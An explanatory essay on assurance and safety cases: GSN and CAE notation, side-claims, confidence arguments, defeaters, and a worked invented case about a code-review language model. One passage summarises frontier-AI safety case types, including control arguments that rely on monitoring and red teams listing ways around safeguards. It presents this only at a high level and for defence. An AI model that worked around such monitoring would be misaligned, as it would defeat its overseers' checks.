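# Assurance-case methods for finding unsupported premises in AI safety arguments

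## What an assurance case is and what makes a premise unsupported

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security or dependability, in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case, and it argues that the system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a 2007 British Ministry of Defence standard, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An assurance case can look complete and still depend on a premise that nobody has shown to be true. Safety engineers have developed several ways to find such premises, and AI researchers have begun to adopt them.

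Engineers write these arguments because testing alone rarely settles whether a critical system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the arithmetic for airliners. Certification rules require a catastrophic failure to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole service life of an aircraft type, which works out to about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. They would therefore need roughly a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years, to support the required rate. Regulators still certify aircraft, because engineers have other grounds for thinking that few critical faults remain. In an assurance case, engineers write down those grounds and explain why they are enough.

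### Where the method came from

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs in the 1950s, after the 1957 Windscale reactor accident, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. The early ones were prose narratives. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reports that in the late 1970s, engineers considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. The chemical industry took up safety cases after the Flixborough explosion of 1974, which killed 28 people, and the offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) was among the first to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning the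 most capable general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made safety cases a research agenda the same year. Feakins and colleagues also find them in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but think the AI versions leave out much of what made the older ones useful.

### The parts of a case

The top claim is the conclusion that the whole case is meant to establish. Lower claims support it, and further claims support those, until the argument reaches evidence, which consists of observations, measurements or experiments on the system or its design. A leaf claim is one that rests directly on evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, describes this structure as a "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence".

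One more part does most of the work in what follows. A side-claim (also called a warrant) is a stated premise that says why the claims or evidence below a step are enough for the claim above it. Rushby has a simple example from aviation. An engineer argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, safe on the ground and safe in transition between the two. That works only if the aircraft has no other operating modes, and "there are no other modes" is the side-claim. Written out, with C for the claim above, S₁ to Sₙ for the claims below and W for the side-claim, each step has the form:

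(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) implies C

Logically W is just one more premise. It deserves a name because people tend to forget it.

Engineers disagree about how strictly to read "implies". Those who developed the first structured safety cases accepted steps in which the lower claims strongly support the upper one without guaranteeing it, since evidence about a real system is always incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, so that C must be true if W and the lower claims are. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the one above, they argue, then either the step is fallacious or some claim is missing. Rushby himself called this standard radical and left open whether it was feasible in practice. It is still attractive for finding gaps, because it treats a gap as a missing claim that someone can write down and check, whereas the looser reading can let the gap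 pass on a general impression that the support is fairly strong.

### A small invented case

The following argument is made up, and deliberately thin. A company wants to use a language model to review code. Someone plants 1,000 errors in a set of files, one to a file, and runs the model over them. The model reports 980. On that basis the company writes a one-step case:

- Top claim: staff can rely on the model to report errors in code.
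- Leaf claim: the model reported 980 of 1,000 planted errors in a test.
- Evidence: the record of the test, with the files, the model's reports and the score for each.

For the top claim to follow, at least four other things have to be true.

- The planted errors resemble real ones.
- The model behaves in use as it does under test.
- The scoring is right.
- 98% is enough.

With 1,000 trials, the usual 95% margin of error around 98% is a little under one percentage point each way, so the size of the test is not the problem. More tests of the same kind would only shrink this already small margin.

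The test can mislead staff if the planted errors don't resemble real ones. Suppose one real error in five is of a type nobody planted, such as a fault that appears only when two files interact, and the model catches half of those and 98% of the rest. Its true catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 88%. Staff would miss nearly 12 errors in every hundred instead of the 2 they expected from the test, and they couldn't detect the difference from the test record.

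The premise about behaviour in use can fail even when the errors are realistic, because staff may give the model longer files or vaguer instructions than the testers did. Clymer and colleagues call the general problem distribution shift, which means that people deploy a system in a different setting from the one where they evaluated it.

Scoring belongs lower in the argument, between the test record and the leaf claim. If the scoring program gave credit whenever the model named the right file, even with the wrong fault, the figure of 980 is too high. No test of the model can show whether 98% is enough. That depends on what the code does, what the 20 missed errors have in common, and whether anybody else will look at the code afterwards. A miss rate that is tolerable for an internal web page may be far too high for an infusion pump controller.

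In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, evidence first supports a claim about "something measured", here the 980 of 1,000. A further step, with its own justification, is needed to get from that to a claim about "something useful", here that staff can rely on the model. The invented case takes this second step without justifying it, and three of its four premises are implicit in that step.

### Five ways for a premise to lack support

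An unsupported premise is something the top claim depends on for which the case gives no adequate evidence or argument, whether or not anyone has stated it. The word covers several different faults. Suppose the company now tries to repair its case, and does it badly:

| Kind of unsupported premise | How it would look in the code-review case |
|---|---|
| A claim left undeveloped | The author adds "the scoring is right" as a claim, writes "to do" beside it and attaches nothing. |
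| An assumption with nothing under it | The author writes "we assume that the model behaves in use as it does under test" and moves on. |
| An unstated inference | The argument still runs from planted errors to errors in general, and no sentence says that the two are alike. |
| Evidence that does not bear on the claim as used | To show that 98% is enough, the author cites a survey in which staff liked the model. |
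| A possibility nobody listed | The model also flags so much correct code that staff stop reading its reports. |

Inspection will find undeveloped claims and bare assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby restrict the form of their arguments so tightly that part of the checking is purely structural: the parts must connect, there must be a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or a marked assumption. Software can check this without interpreting the text. The check rejects a claim with nothing under it but accepts a declared assumption, which is a legitimate end point. Because assumptions are marked, a reviewer can find them all and ask what supports each one. Deciding whether an assumption is harmless still requires knowledge of the system.

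An unsupported premise can be easy to find and still be missed or ignored. In September 2006 fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. It had a safety case, which the manufacturers had taken four years to complete. Haddon-Cave, who had led the inquiry, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that 40% of the risks in that safety case, including the fatal one, had never been properly closed off or mitigated. The safety case also failed to address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started. Detecting an open item of that kind takes no special method, only a reader who does not already assume the aircraft is safe. Haddon-Cave complained that people writing military safety cases generally set out to argue that the equipment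 was safe when they should have been asking why it might not be.

Unstated inferences are harder to find because nothing on the page shows that they are missing. A reviewer has to take each step and ask whether everything below it could be true while the claim above it is false. In the code-review case, this could happen if real errors are unlike planted ones, but recognizing that requires some knowledge of code, and a structural check will not reveal it. The software that Bloomfield and Rushby describe treats every step as sound until a person attaches an objection. Once somebody writes the missing inference down, it becomes an ordinary claim with no support under it, which anyone can find. Much of the practical value of these methods probably comes from making unstated inferences visible in this way.

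Spotting evidence that doesn't support its claim takes the same kind of judgement. This flaw may be more deceptive, because a claim with evidence attached looks finished. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted the bullet holes in returning planes to decide where to add armour. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour. The counts were accurate, but every plane in the sample had survived, so they showed where a plane could take damage and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald drew a different conclusion from the same counts and advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

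Nobody has a method that is guaranteed to find every possibility missing from a list. The false alarms in the last row of the table show why. Even if a reviewer established all four of the premises listed earlier beyond reasonable doubt, the staff would still be ignoring the model's reports. Adding this problem to the list doesn't reveal what else is missing. Rushby describes the difficulty as basic to all assurance because, in the limit, engineers would have to think of every circumstance a system will meet and everything that could go wrong, but they have finite resources to search spaces that may be infinite.

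The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", with hazards identified by a thorough and systematic process. The process is the part an inspector can check. Similarly, when an argument goes through a system's hazards one by one, Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that the list contains them all. They allow that evidence of a well-accepted hazard analysis, diligently carried out, might be enough to support this claim. Such evidence concerns how well people searched and cannot directly show that they missed nothing. The side-claim is still worth including because a critic can challenge it with a single counterexample, while a list without the claim doesn't invite that challenge. Recording reasons for doubt, which engineers call defeaters, makes the search more deliberate but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

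### Four arguments for the safety of frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer could put in a safety case for an advanced AI system into four types.

- Inability: the system lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system cannot cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, such as monitoring, whatever it could do without them.
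- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to lean on these roughly in that order as systems grow more powerful.

Each type has its own weak premises. In an inability argument, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could use the system to do harm, designs test tasks that anyone following those plans would have to manage, and shows that the system fails the tasks even after further training aimed at passing them. The conclusion depends on the red team being about as inventive as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues concede that this could be hard to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. An inability argument can therefore fail because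 of a possibility nobody listed, and so can a control argument, which also relies on a red team to list ways around the safeguards. Trustworthiness arguments depend on the system behaving in use as it did under evaluation, which is the second premise of the code-review case with far more at stake. Deference arguments rely on the verdict of an AI adviser, so they need a trustworthiness argument for that adviser and inherit any unsupported premises in it.

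## Argument diagrams that show where support is missing

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. This makes the argument easier to question, though no stronger. A reader can see which claims have nothing beneath them, and can point to the line between two boxes and ask why the lower one supports the upper. The two widely used notations are goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s, and claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), which the London firm Adelard developed. Rushby found that they differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, though CAE puts more emphasis on justifying each step in words and GSN puts more on the overall structure.

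### The elements of GSN

*Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is the current definition of GSN. Volunteers from the club maintain it. The notation has six basic elements and a marker for unfinished work. The examples come from the invented case in which a company tests a code-review model on planted errors.

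| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim | Staff can rely on the model to report errors in code |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the lower goals support the one above | Argument by appeal to a test on planted errors |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | The test record |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | The list of programming languages in use |
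| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support | The model behaves in use as it does under test |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for including a claim or taking an approach | Planting errors allows an exact count of misses |
| Undeveloped marker | Hollow diamond below a goal or strategy | Notice that nobody has developed this line of argument | Placed under "The scoring is right" |

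Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads run sideways to contexts, assumptions and justifications. An assumption attached to a claim also applies to everything below that claim, so the whole case can depend on one assumption, drawn as an oval near the top of the diagram.

The oval and the diamond make two kinds of gap easy to find if authors put each statement in the right shape. A strategy only describes the reasoning, and the working group advises that deleting every strategy should leave the logic intact. If an author writes a claim into a strategy, the diagram has no proper place to support it, and readers may not notice that support is missing. Context boxes can also hide claims. In one of the group's examples of bad practice, the author claims a very low failure rate and writes "System has no common mode failures" in the context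 box beside it, meaning that no shared fault will make several components fail in the same way. A reader who searches the ovals for assumptions will miss this one.

Version 3 added a way to record objections. A critic draws a dashed arrow from a counter-claim, or from contrary evidence, to any element or link in the diagram, and a cross marks whatever the objection defeats. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, relates this addition to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. The standard warns that critics can easily challenge a piece of evidence when the fault lies in what the author infers from it. In the code-review case, someone who thinks real errors are harder to find than planted ones should challenge the link between the count of 980 and the top claim, since the count itself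 may be accurate.

### A separate argument for a single link

A link may need more defence than fits in an oval. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed writing two arguments where engineers had tended to write one. The safety argument explains why the system is safe, and a separate confidence argument explains why anyone should trust the structure and basis of the safety argument. The two connect at assurance claim points, which appear in GSN as small solid squares on a link, each labelled with a reference to its own confidence argument. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) describes the typical use. If a safety argument covers the mitigation of all hazards, engineers need a confidence argument that they have identified all of them.

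The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group works through a made-up insulin pump. Its safety argument refers to the pump's design documents, and two claim points concern them. At the first, the author has to show that the documents are trustworthy, for instance that nobody used an outdated version. At the second, the author has to show that they describe the pump in question, which they might not if a patient has altered it. The confidence argument on this second point rests on three premises:

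- People generally consider this group of patients responsible.
- Nobody has reported tampering.
- The pump's own checks would very probably reveal it.

The first two are weak because patients who alter their pumps may not report it, but engineers can test the third. A reader of the main diagram would have seen only a reference to design documents and probably would not have thought about tampering.

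The drawback of this separation is that confidence arguments can sit in another part of the case, where a hurried reader will not look. A square with no confidence argument is still easy to detect, since the standard requires a confidence argument for every claim point.

### Five kinds of step and the premises they need

CAE users can limit themselves to a few standard kinds of step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, name five, which they call blocks, and expect the short menu to leave authors less "bewildered by choice". For decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, they ask for evidence that the list of parts is complete and that the whole has the property if every part has it. The same reasoning gives a side-claim for each of the other blocks:

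| Block | A step in the code-review case | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence incorporation: accept a claim directly from evidence | From the test record to "the model reported 980 of 1,000 planted errors" | The scoring credited only correct reports. |
| Calculation: work out one value from others | From 980 of 1,000 to "the model catches about 98% of errors of this kind" | The planted errors are a fair sample of their kind. |
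| Substitution: move from one thing to an equivalent thing | From planted errors to real ones | Real errors are no harder to find than planted ones. |
| Concretion: give a vague claim a precise meaning | From "the model catches 98% of real errors" to "staff can rely on the model" | Staff need nothing from the model beyond that catch rate. |
| Decomposition: divide a claim into parts | From "it works on Python" and "it works on C" to "it works on the company's code" | The company uses no other language, and files that combine the two cause no new problem. |

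Unlike the other steps, evidence incorporation always involves a human judgement that the evidence is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby hold the other steps to a deductive standard, for which they borrow the name "natural language deductivism". This standard treats an argument in ordinary language as an approximation to a valid proof, but the premises need only be reasonable or plausible, so the conclusion is no more certain than they are.

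The rule exposes hidden premises because a single counterexample breaks a step. An author who needed only strong support could cite the 980 successes and stop, but one who needs the conclusion to follow must address any case in which the count of 980 is correct and staff still cannot rely on the model. The only way to repair the step without changing the conclusion is to add a claim that excludes the case, and that claim then needs its own evidence.

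Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an argument that a test process is sound. It has three sub-claims: the method of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. The conclusion follows only if nothing else could spoil a test. Stating this premise as a side-claim makes it clear that it needs its own support, such as a hazard analysis of testing, which reviewers might not think to request if the premise were left implicit.

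### From a diagram to a list of unsupported premises

A reviewer can turn these ideas into the procedure below. Its checks on shapes and evidence come from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, and its test of each step comes from Bloomfield and Rushby.

1. Draw the argument as its author wrote it, with one claim to a box, and add nothing.
2. List every assumption, and every goal that has a hollow diamond or nothing at all beneath it.
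3. Read the strategies, contexts and justifications. Move any claim found there into a goal of its own, and list it if it has no support.
4. At each link between claims, describe a situation in which everything below is true and the claim above is false. Write a side-claim that rules it out. Repeat until nobody can think of another.
5. Where a step goes through a list, add the claims that the list is complete and that the whole has the property if every part does.
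6. At each link to evidence, ask whether the evidence concerns the same system, version, setting and property as the claim. Write down what would bridge any difference.
7. Search the case, including any confidence arguments, for support for each premise from steps 4 to 6. List those that have too little.

The diagram of the original code-review case has only two goals, one link between them and one circle. Steps 2 and 3 yield no premises, because the author marked no assumptions and the only branch ends in evidence. The other steps yield seven.

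- Real errors are no harder for the model to find than planted ones (step 4).
- The model does as well with the staff's files and instructions as with the testers' (step 4).
- The company can tolerate the errors that the model misses (step 4).
- The model raises few enough false alarms that staff keep reading its reports (step 4).
- Nothing else could make the test misleading (step 5).
- The scoring credited only correct reports (step 6).
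- Staff use the same version of the model that the company tested (step 6).

Nothing in the case supports any of the seven, so step 7 leaves them all on the list. The last is new. It is easy to overlook because the author calls both versions "the model", and a developer's update could suddenly make it false. The completeness premise comes from the procedure, because step 4 creates a list of the ways the test might mislead. The original argument contained no list.

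These gaps would take very different amounts of work to close. Someone could settle the version question in minutes from the company's records. Comparing planted errors with real ones might take weeks of reading old faults, and no amount of work would fully establish that nothing else could go wrong. If evidence isn't available, the working group advises authors to weaken the claim until the evidence they have supports it, then recheck every claim higher up. The company might claim only that the model is a useful second check on files that a person also reviews. For that to be true, the model has to catch some errors that people miss without wasting too much of their time.

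Step 4 relies on imagination, so two reviewers may well stop in different places. The procedure still gives them a reason to look at each link and a place to record what they find.

### What a tidy diagram can hide

A diagram can satisfy every rule of the notation and still rest on poor evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine engineers who claim that their method of judging test results is sound and cite a record of extensive checks. But the engineers made those checks on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence is worth nothing unless somebody knows more about what changed. Reviewers would catch this at step 6, but only if they open the file. The working group likewise tells reviewers to check that each item of evidence exists and supports the claim above it.

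A diagram can also look finished when it leaves out the premise that its author has covered all cases. In the standard's running example, the author argues that a factory press is acceptably safe by addressing "all identified operating hazards". The diagram then branches into three hazards, each about a worker's hands or upper body getting trapped. The author never claims that these are the only hazards, and the diagram omits electric shock, for instance. Elsewhere in the standard, an author who argues from the elimination of all hazards attaches the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified". This premise still has no support, but a reader can find it. In a third example, about software, the author makes completeness a claim with its own confidence argument. Only this third author has to explain why anyone should believe the list is complete.

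Changing working practices may be more urgent than improving the diagrams. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, takes up three familiar complaints: authors look for evidence that confirms their views, write the case after the design is complete, and treat it as paperwork. Hawkins helped to devise claim points, but he argues that changing how people produce safety cases will do more about these faults than new notations or tools. The press example is consistent with this, since GSN already had a symbol for the missing premise and the author had no reason to use it.

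### Whether every step can be deductive

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group regards assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but do not guarantee it. It warns reviewers against chasing "an unattainable deductive argument". In one of its examples, someone concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, but the conclusion fails if the vehicle is on a private road. In theory a critic can always find another fact like this, so reviewers have to judge when to stop.

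A deductivist would reply by adding a side-claim that the vehicle is on a public road with a limit below 80 mph. This replaces a vague worry about the inference with a specific question that can be checked on a map, though it doesn't make the conclusion any more certain. The next critic may suggest that the vehicle is an ambulance, and the author can check that too. Eventually the author has to write something like "no other exemption applies", which can't be checked in the same way. The working group is right that the process has no natural end, but every earlier side-claim gave somebody something definite to check.

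Another weakness of the deductive rule is that an author can obey it without learning anything. The side-claim "if all the claims below this step are true, then the claim above is true" makes any step valid. It is the weakest side-claim that does so, because every other one that works implies it. For early design, when they expect gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software attach the empty side-claim "something missing here" to an unfinished step and leave it without evidence as a reminder. In a finished case, an empty side-claim would only hide the gap. A useful side-claim is one that people can investigate without already knowing whether the step works, such as a claim about the type of road or the version of a model.

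The two positions are close, and differ mostly on how long to keep looking for gaps. In GSN, an author who draws a support arrow asserts that the lower goals, if true, are sufficient to establish the upper one, so a counterexample counts against the author there too. Rushby's reason to keep looking for some time is that nobody has a satisfactory and generally agreed way to assess an inductive argument. If a step is deductive, reviewers can check the reasoning by its form alone and spend their effort on the premises. If it is inductive, they also have to judge how much is missing from the step. For the narrower purpose of finding gaps, the deductive standard seems better, even in cases that never fully meet it.

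### What software can check

The working group suggests that, besides checking that the parts of a case connect and that every branch ends properly, tools could look for circular arguments and evidence with no clear role. The original code-review case would pass all of these checks.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, tried to go further and check what the statements mean, which, as far as they knew, nobody had automated before. In their method, an author first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment", from their case for an open-source drone, the object is the software, the property is fitness for purpose and the environment is the intended one. A program then translates the whole case into logical rules,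 and the researchers write further rules for the qualities they want, such as consistency. Finally, a reasoning program called s(CASP) works down from the top claim and tries to prove it. If it fails, it produces an explanation that a person can read. It can also treat a claim as false when it finds no proof, so it can draw conclusions from missing support.

Murugesan and colleagues explain the need for such checks with a family deciding whether a student named Tim is a safe driver. The case contains three gaps:

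- One claim is that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial mentions a minor one.
- Tim's licence may come from a different state from the one where he will drive.
- Nobody has offered a claim or evidence about the condition of his car.

The first two are mismatches that a program can find by comparing details people have entered. The third is a premise that appears nowhere in the case. Presumably a program could detect it only if somebody had already written a rule that safe driving requires a roadworthy car, and whoever thought of that rule would already have found most of the gap. The researchers also report trials on industrial cases from aviation and nuclear power. They used language models to fill in the objects, properties and environments, but describe this automated support as limited.

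In the code-review case, the result would depend on how the author fills in those fields. If the author enters "test on planted errors" as the environment for the leaf claim and "daily use by staff" for the top claim, a rule that compares environments could flag the difference. That would draw attention to the premise that the model behaves in use as it does under test. If the author enters "code review" for both, the fields match and the program flags nothing.

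## How defeaters record and resolve doubts

Even when software flags nothing, a reviewer may suspect that planted errors are easier to find than real ones. They can record this doubt in the assurance case as a defeater, a statement that, if true, is a reason to stop believing part of the argument. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, a defeater appears in the diagram as a red oval pointing at whatever it challenges, and the case is incomplete until someone has dealt with it.

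### From philosophy to safety engineering

The idea of a defeater comes from the study of defeasible reasoning, in which people draw conclusions that they may have to withdraw when they learn more. Someone who is told that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to a 1987 work by the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the grounds given for it, though the claim may still be true. Assurance engineers later added undermining defeaters, which challenge the evidence.

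Defeaters also reached engineering through the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument includes "rebuttals", the exceptional conditions under which an argument fails. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* credits Kelly, who helped develop assurance claim points, with first applying defeaters based on this model to assurance cases. Kelly used them in the last stage of a procedure for reviewing arguments.

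Logicians who work on defeasible reasoning study what to conclude while premises still conflict, as an emergency physician must before all the test results are in. Bloomfield and Rushby found little else in that field useful, because they expect engineers to resolve the conflicts before anyone relies on the system. Until then, engineers mainly need to know which parts of the argument are in doubt.

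Each type of defeater has a natural target in the code-review case:

| Type | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim that staff can rely on the model | An outside auditor found 30 real faults in files the model had reviewed, and the model had missed 9 of them. |
| Undercutting | The step from the count of 980 to that claim | Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. |
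| Undermining | The test record | The scoring program gave credit whenever the model named the right file. |

Distinguishing the three types of defeater is useful because they call for different repairs. If the auditor is right, a better argument won't help, and the company has to improve the model or claim less for it. To answer the undercutting defeater, the company can keep its count but has to compare the planted errors with real ones. It can settle the third by scoring the test again. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, suggests that reviewers use the three types to organize their criticism.

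### From a vague doubt to a decision

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out what should happen to a defeater once someone has raised it. It may start as little more than "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody then sharpens it into a specific claim and builds a sub-argument beneath it, with its own evidence, to find out whether it is true. The investigation can end in three ways:

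- Refuted: the doubt is mistaken and the original argument stands. Engineers can keep the defeater as a comment for the next reader who has the same worry.
- Sustained: the doubt is correct. Engineers have to change the argument and sometimes the system, perhaps by adding a monitor that catches the dangerous condition in operation.
- Accepted as a residual doubt: the doubt may be correct, but engineers judge the risk tolerable and record why.

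Engineers can refute a defeater by attaching a second defeater to it. For example, a critic may cite a date in the test record to object that the company tested an old version of the model. A colleague may answer that the date shows only when somebody copied the file. This answer helps because it adds a new fact. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a chain in which a critic answers "A" with "not A" and the author replies "not not A", because such an exchange adds nothing new.

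Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning that they question a claim without contradicting it. For example, the doubt that real errors may be harder to find than planted ones does not contradict the claim that staff can rely on the model, because the difference could be slight enough that they still can. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, such as "staff cannot rely on the model". Refuting it establishes the original claim, and sustaining it shows that the claim is false. Some engineers build whole arguments by refuting defeaters, a method called eliminative argumentation.

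### How one doubt reaches the top claim

Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. For exploratory defeaters the rules are as follows.

| State of the defeater | Effect on the claim it challenges | What engineers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation missing or unfinished | The claim becomes unsupported. | Investigate the doubt. |
| Sustained | The claim becomes unsupported. | Revise the argument, and perhaps the system. |
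| Refuted | None | Keep the defeater as a comment if it might help a later reader. |
| Accepted as a residual doubt | None | Justify accepting the risk. |

An unresolved defeater leaves the claim it challenges unsupported, however much evidence that claim has. In an ordinary step, the upper claim counts as true only if the side-claim and all the claims below it are true, so every claim on the path above the challenged one also becomes unsupported, including the top claim.

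Those upper claims may still be true. Inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. If the test on planted errors turns out to be worthless, the model may still be reliable, but the company has lost its reason for thinking so.

Under these rules, a half-formed worry has the same effect as a proven flaw. That seems acceptable when the aim is to find what needs work, although it doesn't show what to tackle first. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, takes a graded approach. A doubt that is not very credible but that nobody can rule out reduces confidence in the claim above it. This gives more information about relative weakness, but it also makes it easier to leave a doubt open, since doing so may lower the score only slightly.

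The three-valued rules also carry doubt only upwards, from a claim to the claims it supports. Suppose a critic objects that "rely on" should cover false alarms as well as missed errors. The company may then have run the wrong test, yet the claims about that test keep the value "true". Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this but say that no calculation can determine which parts of an argument need changing.

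### A worked example: the new light

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has installed a light and wants assurance that it is OK. The argument has three claims (the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK) and a side-claim that nothing else needs considering. All four have support, so the top claim, that the light is OK, is true.

A critic now attaches a defeater to the side-claim, saying that the three cases are not enough. The side-claim immediately becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, even though nobody has investigated the defeater yet.

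Investigation shows that the doubt is about time, because the bulb, switch or wiring might work now but fail soon. These three possibilities go beneath the defeater as alternatives, any one of which would sustain it. The electrician starts with the bulb and attaches an exact defeater, "the bulb has a long life", to the claim "the bulb is OK now but wears out". Evidence that the bulb is an LED supports the exact defeater, so it is true and the claim that the bulb will wear out is false.

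The top claim is still unsupported because nobody has checked the switch or the wiring. Under the published rules, refuting those two possibilities as well would not be enough. If any one of a set of alternatives is true, the claim above them is true. Otherwise that claim is unsupported, even if all the alternatives are false. In this example, the light could still fail in a fourth way. To refute the critic's doubt, the electrician would have to argue directly that the original three cases are sufficient.

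The critic is right in this example, so it is better to revise the case. The electrician defines "OK" as working now and continuing to work for a stated time under a stated pattern of use, then argues for the present and the future separately. The electrician can then mark the original defeater "addressed" and note what changed. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in practice engineers would revise the case as soon as they saw that future failure mattered, without working through all the earlier steps.

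Now suppose part of the cable runs behind tiles and the electrician cannot inspect it without breaking them. If the owner accepts the small risk of a hidden fault and somebody records why, this becomes a residual doubt. The rules then assign the defeater the value "false", and the top claim can be true again. A reader cannot tell from the top claim alone whether a doubt was disproved or accepted, so anyone searching for unsupported premises should read the list of residual doubts.

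### What engineers may leave unresolved

Bloomfield and Rushby grade residual doubts by risk, considering both the likelihood and the consequences of a failure. A doubt is significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern on its own, and engineers must then eliminate or reduce it. It is minor if it falls below the threshold but many like it might together exceed it, so that 10 might be acceptable but not 100. It is negligible if even many such doubts together stay below the threshold. Expert judgement sets both the threshold and the grades.

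They also derive a limit on how much these doubts can matter. If the top claim is false, at least one of three things must have gone wrong: a reasoning step has a gap, a piece of evidence fails to establish its claim, or a logically valid step does not apply in its context. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so:

P(top claim is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

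If the three terms are 1%, 2% and 1%, the top claim has at most a 4% chance of being false. The calculation assumes that engineers have identified all the residual doubts, because a doubt that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum, however serious it is.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a fourth category, contextual doubt, for outside conditions that affect safety but are beyond developers' control. It suggests monitoring a system in operation as one way to manage doubts about what happens after deployment. In the code-review case, the company might have good evidence about today's files but no way of knowing what code its staff will write next year.

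### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby want the search for defeaters to be as systematic as the search for hazards, with a written record like the hazard log engineers already keep. Assurance 2.0 gives more detail on recording doubts than on finding them, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave search methods to a separate report. Several routines for finding doubts are available.

An internal red team might write code with faults that they expect the code-review model to miss. If the model does miss one, the team has a rebutting defeater and evidence for it. But they may never examine the argument itself, and so miss a weak inference that their attacks don't expose.

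In a pre-mortem, people suppose that the project has already failed and write down how that might have happened. If the company's staff imagined that a serious fault had reached customers, one of them might say that everybody had stopped reading the model's reports. Because the exercise works backwards from the failure, it can bring up possibilities that are missing from the diagram.

Checklists make a search for defeaters repeatable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes categories of likely defeaters from a workshop and uses them to prompt questions during reviews of a system's requirements. It also warns against adding disproportionate complexity. Argumentation researchers have compiled similar lists of "critical questions" for about 30 common forms of argument. The list for an appeal to expert opinion has six questions, including how credible the expert is. The quality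 of a checklist depends on the experience used to write it, which is a drawback for a new kind of system.

A team can also appoint a challenger to raise objections, which makes criticism less awkward, though the challenger may know the project too well to question its basic assumptions. The challenger can usefully write what Bloomfield and Rushby call a countercase, an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. If "staff cannot rely on the model" is easy to support, the original case has a problem.

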